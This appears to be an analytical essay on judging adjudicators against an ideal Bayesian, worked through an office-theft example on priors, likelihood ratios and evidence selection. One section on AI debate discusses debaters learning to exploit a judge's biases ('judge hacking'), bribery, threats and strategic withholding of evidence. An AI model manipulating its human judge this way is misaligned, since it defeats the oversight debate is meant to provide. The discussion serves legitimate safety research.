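# Judging Adjudicators Against an Ideal Bayesian When the Priors and the Network Are Disputed

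## How an ideal Bayesian is used as a standard for judges

An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary reasoner who assigns a probability to every claim at issue in a case and revises those probabilities exactly as probability theory requires when evidence comes in. Scholars of evidence law, psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers use this reasoner as a standard for real adjudicators. An adjudicator, or judge for short, is anyone or anything that hears evidence and returns a verdict or a probability, such as a juror, a magistrate or an AI system. A critic works out what the ideal Bayesian would have concluded from the same case, compares the judge's answer with it, and counts any difference against the judge.

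An ideal Bayesian needs a reference model before it can reach any conclusion. The model includes a prior (the probability of each hypothesis before anyone considers the evidence), a list of variables, an account of which variables depend on which, and an account of how someone chose the evidence presented from the evidence that existed. Reasonable people disagree about all of these. A judge whose conclusion differs from the reference model's may have reasoned badly, or may have reasoned well from a different model, and nobody can tell which from the difference alone.

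In law this approach is called legal probabilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) traces it to the early days of probability theory and describes it as still a minority view among legal scholars. Most legal probabilists treat the probabilities as degrees of belief based on the evidence, so a past event can have a probability between 0 and 1 even though it either happened or did not. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), a statistician and an English High Court judge, argue that the laws of probability promote coherent fact-finding and help to avoid unjust contradictions, but they do not claim that a Bayesian approach is sufficient, or even necessary, for finding facts well. They were responding to a 2018 appeal decision that attacked the probabilistic reasoning in an earlier family case. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, argues that a Bayesian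 analysis of a full case is not feasible and sees serious problems in assigning numbers to the probabilities and priors.

The ideal Bayesian standard is most attractive when it exposes a mistake. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an expert testifies that blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and that 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. Concluding from this that the defendant is 95% likely to be the source is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of a match if the defendant is not the source with the probability that he is not the source if he matches. With a prior of 1% that he is the source, and a match certain if he is, the right answer is about 17%, so a juror who says 95% looks badly wrong. But a juror who started with a prior of 50% would correctly reach 95.2%, so the answer alone doesn't show whether a juror committed the fallacy.

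### Bayes' rule and an office theft

The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after conditioning on the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however improbable the evidence is in itself. For example, if 3% of abused children and 3% of children who have not been abused show a rocking movement, then rocking is no evidence of abuse.

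Suppose money goes missing from an office and one employee is suspected. Two witnesses each identify the employee, and each identification is 10 times as probable if the employee is guilty as if the employee is innocent. A badge record has a likelihood ratio of 5. A receipt supports the employee's alibi, and the probability that such a receipt exists is 0.05 if the employee is guilty and 0.5 if innocent, a ratio of 0.1. If the four items of evidence are independent of one another both given guilt and given innocence, their ratios multiply to 10 × 10 × 5 × 0.1 = 50. With a prior probability of guilt of 1/100, the prior odds of 1 to 99 become posterior odds of 50 to 99, and the probability of guilt is 50/149, or 0.336.

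Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, are often easier to work with because multiplication becomes addition and each independent item of evidence adds a fixed amount. In natural logarithms, the case runs as follows.

| | Likelihood ratio | Contribution to log-odds | Log-odds so far | Probability of guilt so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | | −4.60 | 0.010 |
| First witness | 10 | +2.30 | −2.29 | 0.092 |
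| Second witness | 10 | +2.30 | 0.01 | 0.503 |
| Badge record | 5 | +1.61 | 1.62 | 0.835 |
| Alibi receipt | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.68 | 0.336 |

The order of the rows doesn't affect the last line. The receipt exactly cancels one witness; without the receipt, the probability of guilt would be 0.835. The total also illustrates the distinction, emphasized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between the strength of evidence and the posterior. A combined ratio of 50 is strong evidence of guilt, but with this prior the employee is still probably innocent.

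The last step, converting odds to a probability, requires hypotheses that exclude each other and cover every possibility. Guilt and innocence of this theft meet both conditions. Sally Clark was an English mother whose conviction for murdering her two infant sons was reversed on appeal. The encyclopedia's rough calculation puts the odds of murder against natural death in her case at 0.73 to 1, but those odds can't be converted to a probability of murder, because the babies could have died in some other way.

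Bayes' rule does not determine which prior or likelihoods to use. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, describe the rules of probability as "if-then" statements: if your prior odds are 0.1 and your likelihood ratio is 100, your posterior odds should be 10. They conclude that when an expert announces a likelihood ratio, a Bayesian listener treats the announcement as one more piece of evidence and asks how probable it would be for this expert to make it under each hypothesis, rather than simply multiplying their own prior odds by the expert's figure. Many forensic textbooks miss this. In the office theft, likewise, whoever built the reference model assigned the ratio of 10 to the event that a witness identifies the employee, so a witness's claim to be "ten times surer than not" does not by itself justify a ratio of 10.

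### Writing the whole case down as a network

Four items that each bear separately on one question make for easy arithmetic. Cases with more moving parts call for a Bayesian network, which Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging*, define by two ingredients. One is a directed acyclic graph: a set of variables with arrows between them, such that nobody who follows the arrows can return to where they started. The other is a table for each variable, which lists its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows lead into it. (A variable without parents just gets a prior.)

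Multiplying the tables together gives the joint distribution, that is, a probability for every complete combination of values. In their example of four variables, arrows run from A and from C to B, and another runs from C to D, so that

P(A, B, C, D) = P(A) × P(C) × P(B | A, C) × P(D | C).

Every other probability follows from the joint probabilities by summing and dividing. The probability of A and C together is the sum of the joint probabilities over all values of B and D. The probability of A given D is the probability of A and D together divided by the probability of D.

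The network for the office theft has an arrow from guilt to each of the four items and no others. Its joint distribution is the prior for guilt multiplied by the probability of each item given guilt or innocence. That takes nine numbers, one for the prior and two for each item, whereas an unrestricted distribution over five yes-or-no variables takes 31. The network needs fewer numbers only because it omits arrows, and each omission is a substantive assumption. Omitting an arrow between the two witnesses assumes that once we know whether the employee did it, one witness's identification gives no information about the other's. If the witnesses compared notes beforehand, that assumption is false, and it is wrong to multiply 10 by 10.

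### Why AI debate needs a standard for its judge

AI safety researchers also care how a judge handles evidence. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue over a question too hard for a human to answer unaided, and that a human judge then decide which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner, so if the judge has a predictable weakness, the debaters will learn to exploit it. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the researchers regard whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. In their first experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier, and two agents competed to convince it which handwritten digit was in a picture by revealing single pixels. With six pixels revealed, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4%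 to 88.9%.

Theorists of debate often start from an ideal Bayesian judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe an unbiased judge who starts with the true distribution from which the world was drawn as a prior, updates it on each item the debaters reveal, and computes the resulting expectation. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assumes an optimal judge who applies a Bayes test to the total log-likelihood ratio, first of the two systems' initial answers alone and then of those answers together with the debaters' messages. Results for such a judge apply to a real one only to the extent that the real one behaves similarly, so people ask how far real judges depart from the ideal.

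Experiments can sometimes assess judges without an ideal Bayesian by scoring their answers against an answer key. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, scoring judges before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance (p = .068). But debate is meant for questions that have no available answer key, so a critic needs another standard, and the ideal Bayesian is the obvious candidate.

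### Incoherent, miscalibrated, manipulated

A critic who finds that a judge departs from the ideal Bayesian may be making any of three charges, which require quite different kinds of proof.

A judge is incoherent when the judge's own probabilities contradict each other. As Lund and Iyer put it, a prior, a likelihood ratio and a posterior that together break Bayes' rule violate the axioms of probability. Suppose the judge in the office theft says that guilt had a prior probability of 0.01, that the evidence as a whole multiplies the odds by 50, and that guilt now has probability 0.9. These figures are inconsistent, because a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9, while the judge's prior and likelihood ratio give odds of about a half. A critic can point this out without having an opinion about the theft. If the judge reports only the 0.9, however, the critic cannot show that the judge is incoherent,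 because someone with a prior of about 0.15 who agreed about the evidence would reach the same posterior.

A judge is calibrated if, over many resolved cases, a share p of those to which it gives probability p turn out true. One confident verdict against an innocent employee does not show miscalibration, since a calibrated judge who says 0.9 will be wrong one time in ten. Calibration also does not prove skill. If 30% of accused employees are guilty, a judge who ignores all evidence and always says 0.3 is perfectly calibrated. Calibration is still useful in debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports an experiment in which judges gave probabilities, so that they could express low confidence when a debate had taught them little. The paper expresses the hope that debate would remain useful even when it cannot settle a question, provided judges at least avoid being "exploitably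 confidently wrong".

A judge is manipulated when someone with a stake in the outcome steers it away from what the evidence as a whole supports, by choosing what to show or how to present it. Carro and colleagues call it *judge hacking* when AI systems learn to exploit a judge's beliefs and biases. Kovařík and Carey add bribery and threats, which work whether or not the debater could carry them out. Of all the charges against a judge's answer, manipulation depends most on a reference model, because the critic needs a view of what the judge would and should have concluded without the steering.

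A judge can be coherent, and calibrated over a career, and still be manipulated in a particular case. One change to the office theft example is enough to show this.

### Two gaps

Suppose a debater arguing for guilt presents the two identifications and the badge record, and nobody produces the receipt. A judge who applies the reference model to those three items puts the probability of guilt at 0.835. The judge handled the evidence it saw correctly, but the same model would have given 0.336 with the receipt included.

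It is convenient to split the judge's total distance from the full-evidence answer in two. The selection gap is the reference model's log-odds on the evidence shown minus its log-odds on all the evidence. The processing gap is the judge's log-odds minus the reference model's log-odds on the same evidence, the evidence shown. Added together, they give

judge − reference on all = (judge − reference on shown) + (reference on shown − reference on all).

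In the case just described, the processing gap is 0 and the selection gap is 1.62 − (−0.68) = 2.30, the weight of the missing receipt. If the judge had said 0.95 instead, its log-odds would be 2.94, the processing gap would be 1.32 and the total gap would be 3.63 (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding). The gaps can also have opposite signs. If a judge saw only the three incriminating items and said 0.336, its processing gap would be −2.30, which would cancel the selection gap and make its answer correct for the whole case. This could happen by luck, or perhaps because the judge suspected that someone was withholding evidence.

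Kovařík and Carey derive the selection gap for debates in which two debaters can each reveal N independent items of evidence and the judge updates correctly on every one. Each side presents its strongest items first and uses irrelevant ones when those run out. The judge's final log-odds differ from the full-evidence answer by the difference in strength between the evidence each side has not revealed. In the office theft, a debate of one item each sets a witness against the receipt. The two cancel, leaving the judge at the prior of 0.01. With two items each, the judge hears both witnesses and the receipt, and reaches 0.092. With three each, it also hears the badge record and reaches the full-evidence answer of 0.336. Every statement is true and the judge makes no mistakes in updating, yet in the shortest debate it is off by 3.91 in log-odds. The error favours the accused here because the side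 with more evidence ran out of turns.

The split between the two gaps is a convention that depends on the reference model. The identity holds for any reference model, good or bad, because it subtracts the model's answer on the evidence shown and then adds it back. That answer appears in both gaps, so changing the model can move distance from one to the other. Kovařík and Carey's judge treats the items as though nobody had picked them for effect, a simplification they acknowledge. A reference model that allowed for strategic choice would give a different answer on the same three items, and some of what counted as selection would now count as processing. The sign of a gap can also depend on the model. With a prior of 1/100, the judge who said 0.95 on the three incriminating items was overconfident. With a prior of 1/10, the reference answer on those items is 0.982, and the same judge is too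 cautious. The selection gap is 2.30 with either prior.

### What exactly is in doubt

Bayesian reasoning gives a definite answer once the model is fixed, so when people disagree, the indefiniteness comes from the choice of model. A complete model fixes a joint distribution, and the posterior for guilt is the joint probability of guilt and the evidence, divided by the probability of the evidence. This is a single number, provided that the evidence has non-zero probability in the model. If two people get different posteriors from the same model and evidence, at least one of them has miscalculated.

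It is unclear whether any one model deserves to be the standard. Neil and colleagues describe a trial in which prosecution and defence each bring a complete Bayesian network. Both sides accept the same facts but may disagree about the variables, the arrows, the probability tables and the reliability of the sources. The probability of guilt is close to one in the prosecution's network and well below one in the defence's, though neither side need have made a mathematical mistake. Neil and colleagues propose that the fact-finder weight each network by how well it accounts for the facts, then average the results. This produces one number, but the weighting starts from the fact-finder's own prior over the networks, which another fact-finder may not share. Kovařík and Carey avoid this difficulty because they stipulate the distribution from which the world in their games is drawn and give it to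 the judge, whereas the judge of an office theft has no such distribution.

A case's admissible set is the collection of reference models that count as reasonable for that case. The task is then to separate criticisms of a judge that hold under every model in the set from those that hold only under the critic's preferred model.

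## Where the prior comes from and how much it matters

The probability of guilt in the office theft was 0.336 because the reference model began with a prior of 1/100, which nothing in the story justified. If a hundred people have badges for the building, and ten of them, including the employee, have keys to the drawer that held the money, several priors are possible. Someone who believes the drawer was open that day will count the badge holders and start at 1/100, while someone who believes it was locked will count the key holders and start at 1/10. A third person, who has no reason to favour guilt or innocence, starts at 1/2. All three accept the same four items of evidence, with a combined likelihood ratio of 50, and they end at 0.336, 0.847 and 0.980. Their priors span 4.60 in log-odds, while the evidence contributes 3.91, so the choice of prior can matter more here than all the evidence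 combined.

### Five proposed sources

Subjective Bayesians hold that the prior is the judge's own degree of belief, limited only by coherence. *In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026) applies this view, taken from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, to criminal trials. A judge who gives a hypothesis 10% finds it as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones. In a burglary with a DNA trace, the paper suggests, the judge might start at 1/100 for a suspect found 500 metres from the scene shortly afterwards without an alibi. For a suspect identified only through a national database search, the prior would be one over the size of some relevant population.

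This account isn't meant to single out a true prior, because it holds that none exists. Its advantage is that a judge who states a number gives the parties something to challenge. It is less clear how they would challenge it. Lucia de B. was a Dutch nurse accused of killing patients, and *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* discusses a Bayesian analysis of her case in which any change to the analyst's priors would have led to very different answers. The paper also raises the question of whether the defence could reasonably object to a judge's subjective prior at all. The burglary example raises another difficulty, because "before the evidence" has no meaning until someone decides what counts as evidence. A judge who used the missing alibi to set the prior must not count it again with its own likelihood ratio.

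The principle of indifference is an attempt to improve on personal belief by giving possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. But the answer depends on how the possibilities are listed, as the people who started at 1/2 and 1/100 found. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that the same problem arises with continuous quantities. He asked how probable it is that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle.

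- Pick both endpoints at random on the circumference. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other must land on the arc between the two remaining corners, so the answer is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, then a random point on it as the chord's midpoint. The chord is long enough when the midpoint lies in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Pick the midpoint at random from the whole disc. It must fall within a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

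The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that the answer shouldn't change when someone moves or resizes the circle, and that only 1/2 passes this test. He may be right about chords, but an office theft has no comparable symmetry.

Expert witnesses have also used indifference to set priors in trials. Dale (2022), in *On Rational Jurisprudence*, recounts *State v. Spann*, a criminal case that depended on paternity. The prosecution's expert assumed a 50% prior that the defendant was the father, called this assumption neutral, and combined it with a blood test to get a 96.55% probability of paternity. Defence counsel pointed out that she would have given the same figure even if the defendant had been out of the country at the time of conception. Her numbers imply a likelihood ratio of about 28, which would turn a prior of 1/100 into a posterior of 22%.

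Maximum entropy, which Jaynes also championed, generalizes indifference. It picks the most evenly spread distribution that satisfies the stated constraints, meaning the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p log p. Suppose records show that key holders commit 60% of thefts from office drawers. Maximum entropy then gives each of the ten key holders a probability of 0.06 and each of the other ninety badge holders about 0.004. The calculation is unambiguous, but a critic can ask why that statistic should be imposed and not another. Without a constraint, the method returns equal probabilities over the initial list of possibilities.

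Another approach is to set the prior at 1/N, where N is the number of people who could have committed the crime. The statistician Dennis Lindley took N to be the population of the country. Fenton, Lagnado and colleagues count only the people who were at least as close to the crime scene as the defendant in time and space, and call the result the opportunity prior. Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Methods for Setting a Prior Probability of Guilt*, tested it on simulated thefts, where they knew who was guilty. In each of 1,000 runs, 200 agents moved among eight shops with cameras while a thief stole a wallet. The thief's probability of guilt passed 0.95 in 489 runs with the opportunity prior and in 13 with a fixed prior of 1/100. The opportunity prior also led to a probability of at least 0.95 for an innocent bystander in two runs. When a suspect had the wallet and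 a camera had placed him at the scene, but nobody had caught him in the act, the probability of guilt was 0.7 with the fixed prior and usually more than 0.95 with the opportunity prior.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior, because the network for the opportunity prior also has an extra variable for presence at the scene. It still shows how much the choice of prior can affect the result. But the program had a record of where every agent was at every moment, which a court never has, and a court must also decide how wide an area to search for other suspects. In *Determining the Base Rate for Guilt*, Dahlman (2018) examined several definitions of the possible perpetrators and found that each violated some fundamental principle of criminal justice. Some made the assessment arbitrary, and others produced an unacceptable ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions.

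The last candidate for the prior is the frequency of guilt among the accused in similar cases. Any case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the facts don't determine which class to use, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. Mackor (2025), in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole*, notes the problem for a prior of rain in the Netherlands, which could come from statistics for the year, the month or the particular day, and then sets it aside. It is harder to set aside in a trial. Van Leeuwen and colleagues mention that 90% of Dutch court cases in 2021 ended in a finding of guilt before appeal. A court that took 0.9 as its prior would reach a threshold of 0.95 on evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 2.1. Dahlman (2016), in *Prior Probability and the Presumption of Innocence*, points out that on purely epistemic grounds a court would have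 to treat the decision to prosecute as evidence.

The philosopher James Franklin's proposed remedy is to use the class defined by every feature that correlates with guilt, as long as the estimate stays reliable. But the features an analyst can correlate with guilt depend on the data they have, so two analysts with different records would still get different priors. Bozza and colleagues add that someone must judge whether a statistic is relevant to a person before applying it. If local residents commit 80% of the burglaries in a district, the figure may mean little for a suspect whom police caught at the railway station.

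### Does the presumption of innocence fix the prior?

Some lawyers have looked to the law for the prior. In *State v. Skipper* (1994), the Supreme Court of Connecticut reasoned that the presumption of innocence would require a prior of zero. Since no evidence can raise a prior of zero, the court concluded that Bayes' theorem had no place in a criminal trial. Dale replies that a trial makes no sense unless guilt is possible at the outset. He takes the presumption to govern the verdict, so that a juror given no evidence would have to acquit. The American judge Richard Posner argued that an unbiased factfinder should start with prior odds of 1 to 1.

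Dale proves that Posner's requirement barely constrains a juror. If a juror acquits when there is no testimony and convicts on at least one possible transcript, then for any conviction threshold θ between 1/2 and 1, some Bayesian with a prior of exactly 1/2 would give the same verdicts. One such Bayesian assigns guilt a probability of θ given each transcript on which the juror convicts and 1 − θ given each transcript on which the juror acquits, and gives the two groups of transcripts equal total probability. The prior for guilt is then ½θ + ½(1 − θ) = ½. Even a juror who convicts whenever two witnesses testify, whatever they say, meets the requirement. Agreeing on the prior for guilt therefore achieves little unless people also agree on the likelihoods.

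Dahlman and Kolflaath (2024), in *Presumed Prior, Contextual Prior, and Bizarre Consequences*, defend a single presumed prior for all criminal cases. They argue that if each court chose its own geographical context, similar cases would start from very different numbers, because nobody can say whether the relevant area is the street, the neighbourhood or the borough. The choice of prior can greatly change the posterior. If the only evidence is a partial DNA profile with a likelihood ratio of 2,000, a presumed prior of 1% gives a posterior of 95.3%, while a prior of 1 in 17 million, based on the population of the Netherlands, gives 0.012%.

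Opponents of the presumed prior find this bizarre, since almost 9,000 people in the Netherlands would share the profile and a court could convict any of them. Dahlman and Kolflaath answer that a population prior has the same problem when the evidence is stronger. With a likelihood ratio of 350 million, a prior based on the Dutch population gives a Dutch suspect a probability of 95%. A prior based on the European population gives a matching suspect elsewhere in Europe 32%, and the two add up to 127%. They resolve this by arguing that probabilities from different trials do not belong to one distribution, because the presumption of innocence protects only the person on trial.

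I think this answer works as law, but it weakens the presumed prior as a standard of accuracy. A prior chosen to protect the defendant isn't an estimate, and neither is the posterior that follows from it. If most defendants are guilty, a judge who always starts at 1% and updates perfectly will be badly calibrated, assigning probabilities of guilt that are too low across many cases.

Mackor's article led to two different replies in the journal *Quaestio facti* in 2026. In her model, experts at the Netherlands Forensic Institute might report that a shoe print is 100 to 10,000 times more probable if the suspect's shoe made it, but leave the prior to the court. The court often lacks reliable statistics, so its estimate is subjective. Bozza and colleagues welcome this division of labour and think the problem of the prior comes from a misunderstanding of what probability is. Günther (2026), in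 *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, objects that a model with neither a prior nor a conviction threshold cannot guide anyone, and he derives both from how bad the possible mistakes would be.

Suppose a wrongful conviction is s times as costly as a wrongful acquittal, and correct verdicts cost nothing. Convicting then has the lower expected cost when the probability of guilt exceeds

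θ = s / (s + 1).

Günther interprets the presumption of innocence as requiring a prior of 1 − θ. The prior odds are therefore 1 to s, and since conviction requires odds of s to 1, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio above s². For a threshold of 0.9, that is 81. Purely as a proof of concept, he derives s from maximum Dutch sentences. For murder, s is 10, which gives a threshold of 0.91 and a prior of 0.09. For shoplifting, s is about 1.35, which gives a threshold of 0.57 and a prior of 0.43. If the shoplifting figures applied to the office theft, the employee's probability of guilt would rise from 0.43 to 0.97, and a likelihood ratio of 1.8 would have been enough to convict.

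His threshold follows from his assumptions about costs, but his prior does not. As he acknowledges, any prior below θ would lead a judge to acquit when there is no evidence. His choice of 1 − θ also counts the severity of punishment twice, in the threshold and in the prior. If a legislature doubled the sentence for office theft, the probability that this employee took the money would fall, although nobody had learned anything about the employee. That may be tolerable in a rule for reaching verdicts, but it is strange in a standard for beliefs. Laudan (2013), in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, rejects the whole project and argues that presuming innocence has nothing to do with assigning a low prior.

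### What the prior does to each gap

A dispute about the prior affects some criticisms of a judge much more than others. In the earlier debate where nobody produced the alibi receipt, for example, a judge might report a probability of 0.95 after hearing the three incriminating items.

| Prior | Reference answer on three items | Reference answer on all four | Probability added by omitting the receipt | Selection gap | Processing gap |
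|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.835 | 0.336 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 1.32 |
| 1/10 | 0.982 | 0.847 | 0.13 | 2.30 | −1.07 |
| 1/2 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.02 | 2.30 | −3.27 |

The selection gap is the same in every row, and a short derivation explains why. Let S be the evidence shown and W the evidence withheld. In log-odds, the reference model's two answers are

on the evidence shown: log(prior odds) + log LR(S)

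on all the evidence: log(prior odds) + log LR(S) + log LR(W given S),

where LR(W given S) is the probability of W given guilt and S, divided by its probability given innocence and S. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the prior and leaves

selection gap = −log LR(W given S).

For the receipt this is −log 0.1, or 2.30. A critic can therefore say how far an omission shifted the evidence without defending any prior for guilt. The critic needs a prior to say how much probability the omission added, or whether it changed the verdict. For example, someone who started at 1/2 would have been nearly certain with or without the receipt.

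The derivation requires both hypotheses to be simple, meaning that each fixes the probability of every possible body of evidence. Innocence often isn't simple. Suppose an innocent employee was either out at lunch, in which case the receipt has probability 0.9, or at a desk, in which case it has probability 0.1, and the other three items are equally probable either way. If the two versions of innocence are equally likely, the receipt has probability 0.5 given innocence, as in the original example. If lunch has only a one in four chance, that probability drops to 0.3 and the selection gap drops from 2.30 to 1.79. The gap therefore depends on the prior for lunch given innocence, even though the prior for guilt still cancels.

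The processing gap, however, depends on the prior. As the last column of the table shows, adding any amount to the prior log-odds reduces the judge's gap by the same amount. To call this judge overconfident, a critic has to either defend a prior or establish what prior the judge had, and establishing the judge's prior has its own difficulties.

Small disputes about the prior usually matter less than Günther's example suggests. With a conviction threshold of 0.9, he moves the prior from 0.13 to 0.12, which lowers the posterior from 0.91 to 0.84 and reverses the verdict. But he keeps the overall probability of the evidence fixed at 0.1, so the likelihood ratio also falls, from about 68 to 38.5. If the ratio stays at 68, the posterior falls only to 0.902, and the judge still convicts.

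### Whether more evidence settles the matter

Bozza and colleagues expect strong evidence to "wash out" the prior. They argue that priors of 1 to 2, 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 1,000,000 all lead to the same conclusion if the likelihood ratio from DNA is high enough. That is true, but the ratio must be 19 million to raise odds of 1 to 1,000,000 to a probability of 0.95. Such evidence shrinks the difference in probability. But as long as people agree on the likelihood ratios, a tenfold difference in prior odds remains a tenfold difference in posterior odds, so no amount of evidence reduces the disagreement in log-odds or the dispute about a judge's processing gap.

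Two theorems make the idea of washing out precise. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), consider two people who condition on the same growing sequence of observations and give probability zero to the same events. Each person then assigns probability 1 to their predictions about all future observations becoming arbitrarily close. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), prove a similar result for hypotheses stated in a formal language. They also require the evidence to separate the possible worlds, so that any two worlds differ in the truth of at least one evidence statement. The probability of each hypothesis then converges almost surely to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, and two people who give zero to the same statements will come to agree.

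Both theorems apply only in the limit, so they can't be used to work out how close two people will be after forty items. They also assume that the evidence can eventually settle the question. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), study what happens when people are unsure how to read the signals they receive.

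If 70% of an endless series of reports about the employee point to guilt, anyone who knows that such reports are right 70% of the time will become certain of guilt. But people may not know how reliable the reports are, and may think it possible that 70% would point to guilt even if the employee were innocent, perhaps because the office dislikes the employee. If everyone considers a 70% rate four times as plausible given guilt as given innocence, the whole series multiplies the odds of guilt by only 4. A person who started at a probability of 1/100 ends at 0.04, and a person who started at 1/2 ends at 0.8. They end up agreeing about future reports, as Blackwell and Dubins say they must, but never about guilt. People who disagree about the factor of 4 can end with different probabilities of guilt even if they start from the same prior.

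Acemoglu and his co-authors prove that even a tiny uncertainty about how to read the signals can leave a large disagreement in the limit. But if the probability of serious misreading falls off fast enough, as it does in the tails of a normal distribution, people who are nearly sure how to read the signals will nearly agree.

A single case with a few dozen items of evidence falls far short of the conditions of the limit theorems. The evidence stops when the trial or debate stops, and people often disagree about how reliable the witnesses are, which is the kind of uncertainty that prevents agreement. Even so, a few dozen items can be enough to bring people close together if everyone accepts the likelihoods. Suppose the items are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of either 2 or 1/2. Two people whose priors for guilt are 1/100 and 1/2 come within 0.05 of each other once items for guilt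 outnumber items for innocence by 11, as they would with 22 items for guilt and 11 for innocence. Four items with a combined ratio of 50 would leave the same two people 0.64 apart.

### Whether evidence permits more than one answer

If the parties still disagree about the prior after considering all the available evidence, perhaps at least one of them is irrational. Philosophers call this view uniqueness. It holds that a given body of evidence makes exactly one attitude to a claim rational, and permissivists deny it.

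Roger White defends uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose the evidence allowed one rational person to believe the employee is guilty and another to believe the employee is innocent. A judge who knew this could just as well take a pill that produced one of the two beliefs at random, since either would be rational and weighing the evidence would be no more likely to lead to the truth. Nobody would accept a verdict from the pill, and White concludes that the same evidence can't make both beliefs rational.

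Miriam Schoenfield answers in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that people reason with different epistemic standards, or ways of getting from evidence to belief. A judge who thinks her own standards are especially likely to lead to the truth has a reason to follow them and refuse the pill, even if she grants that someone with other standards is rational too. Thomas Kelly, in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013), adds that people may reasonably differ in how they weigh finding truths against avoiding errors, and so in how much evidence they want before believing something. He also finds uniqueness much less plausible for exact probabilities than for plain belief, since it is hard to accept that the same untidy evidence could make 0.71 rational and 0.72 irrational.

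White's argument is strongest when the permitted answers are far apart. Telling the employee that 0.336 and 0.980 are both perfectly rational would be much like telling the employee about the pill. Permissivism about nearby probabilities is easier to accept, and it doesn't require accepting a prior of 0.999 based on an irrelevant fact such as the employee's haircut. A court might accept several priors as reasonable and convict only if every one of them leads to guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

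If Uniqueness is true, at most one of the priors 1/100, 1/10 and 1/2 is right for the office theft, but a judge's critic can't tell from the thesis which one. The critic still has to argue that the drawer was locked, or that suspects should be counted from the building rather than the city. A judge who disagrees about those things may still have handled the evidence correctly.

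## Which hypotheses and variables the model contains

Assigning probabilities requires a list of possibilities, which the parties disputing the prior took for granted. Suppose the accountant banked the missing money and forgot to tell anyone. A model that includes only theft by the employee and theft by another badge holder assigns no probability, not even zero, to a forgotten deposit.

Lund and Iyer require the list to be exhaustive for the person updating, so it must include every hypothesis that person gives a non-zero prior. A judge who takes the forgotten deposit seriously needs a longer list than a critic who never thought of it.

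### Neutral between two hypotheses

A likelihood ratio compares a hypothesis with one rival, and the choice of rival can determine whether evidence looks incriminating. *Problems with the Likelihood Ratio method for determining probative value of evidence* (Fenton, 2016) describes a hypothetical defendant, Fred, whose DNA profile matches a sample from a crime scene. One person in 10,000 has this profile, but Fred has an identical twin, Joe. The match is certain whether Fred or Joe left the sample, so the likelihood ratio for those two hypotheses is 1, and Fred's lawyers ask the court to exclude the match as neutral.

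People who consider only Fred and Joe leave out other possible sources. If Fred, Joe and some third person are equally likely sources beforehand, the match nearly eliminates the third person and raises Fred's probability from 33% to just under 50%. If Joe has a good alibi that lowers his prior to 2%, and the other two share the rest equally, the match raises Fred's probability from 49% to 96%.

The general rule follows from writing Bayes' rule for a single hypothesis H and evidence E:

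P(H | E) / P(H) = P(E | H) / P(E).

The probability of the evidence, P(E), is an average over every hypothesis on the list. When two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, both become more probable if the remaining hypotheses make the evidence less probable, and both become less probable if they make it more probable. A likelihood ratio of 1 between the two is therefore not enough to determine whether their probabilities will rise or fall.

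Even a large likelihood ratio can mislead if the model leaves out a hypothesis. In Fenton's *Confusion over the Likelihood Ratio* (2016), a man claims he can make a fair coin land heads 90% of the time, then tosses ten heads in a row. This is about 350 times more probable if he has the skill than if he is just lucky. But he may be using a double-headed coin. If skill, luck and a double-headed coin each start with a probability of 1/3, the probability of skill falls to 0.26, because a double-headed coin always lands heads.

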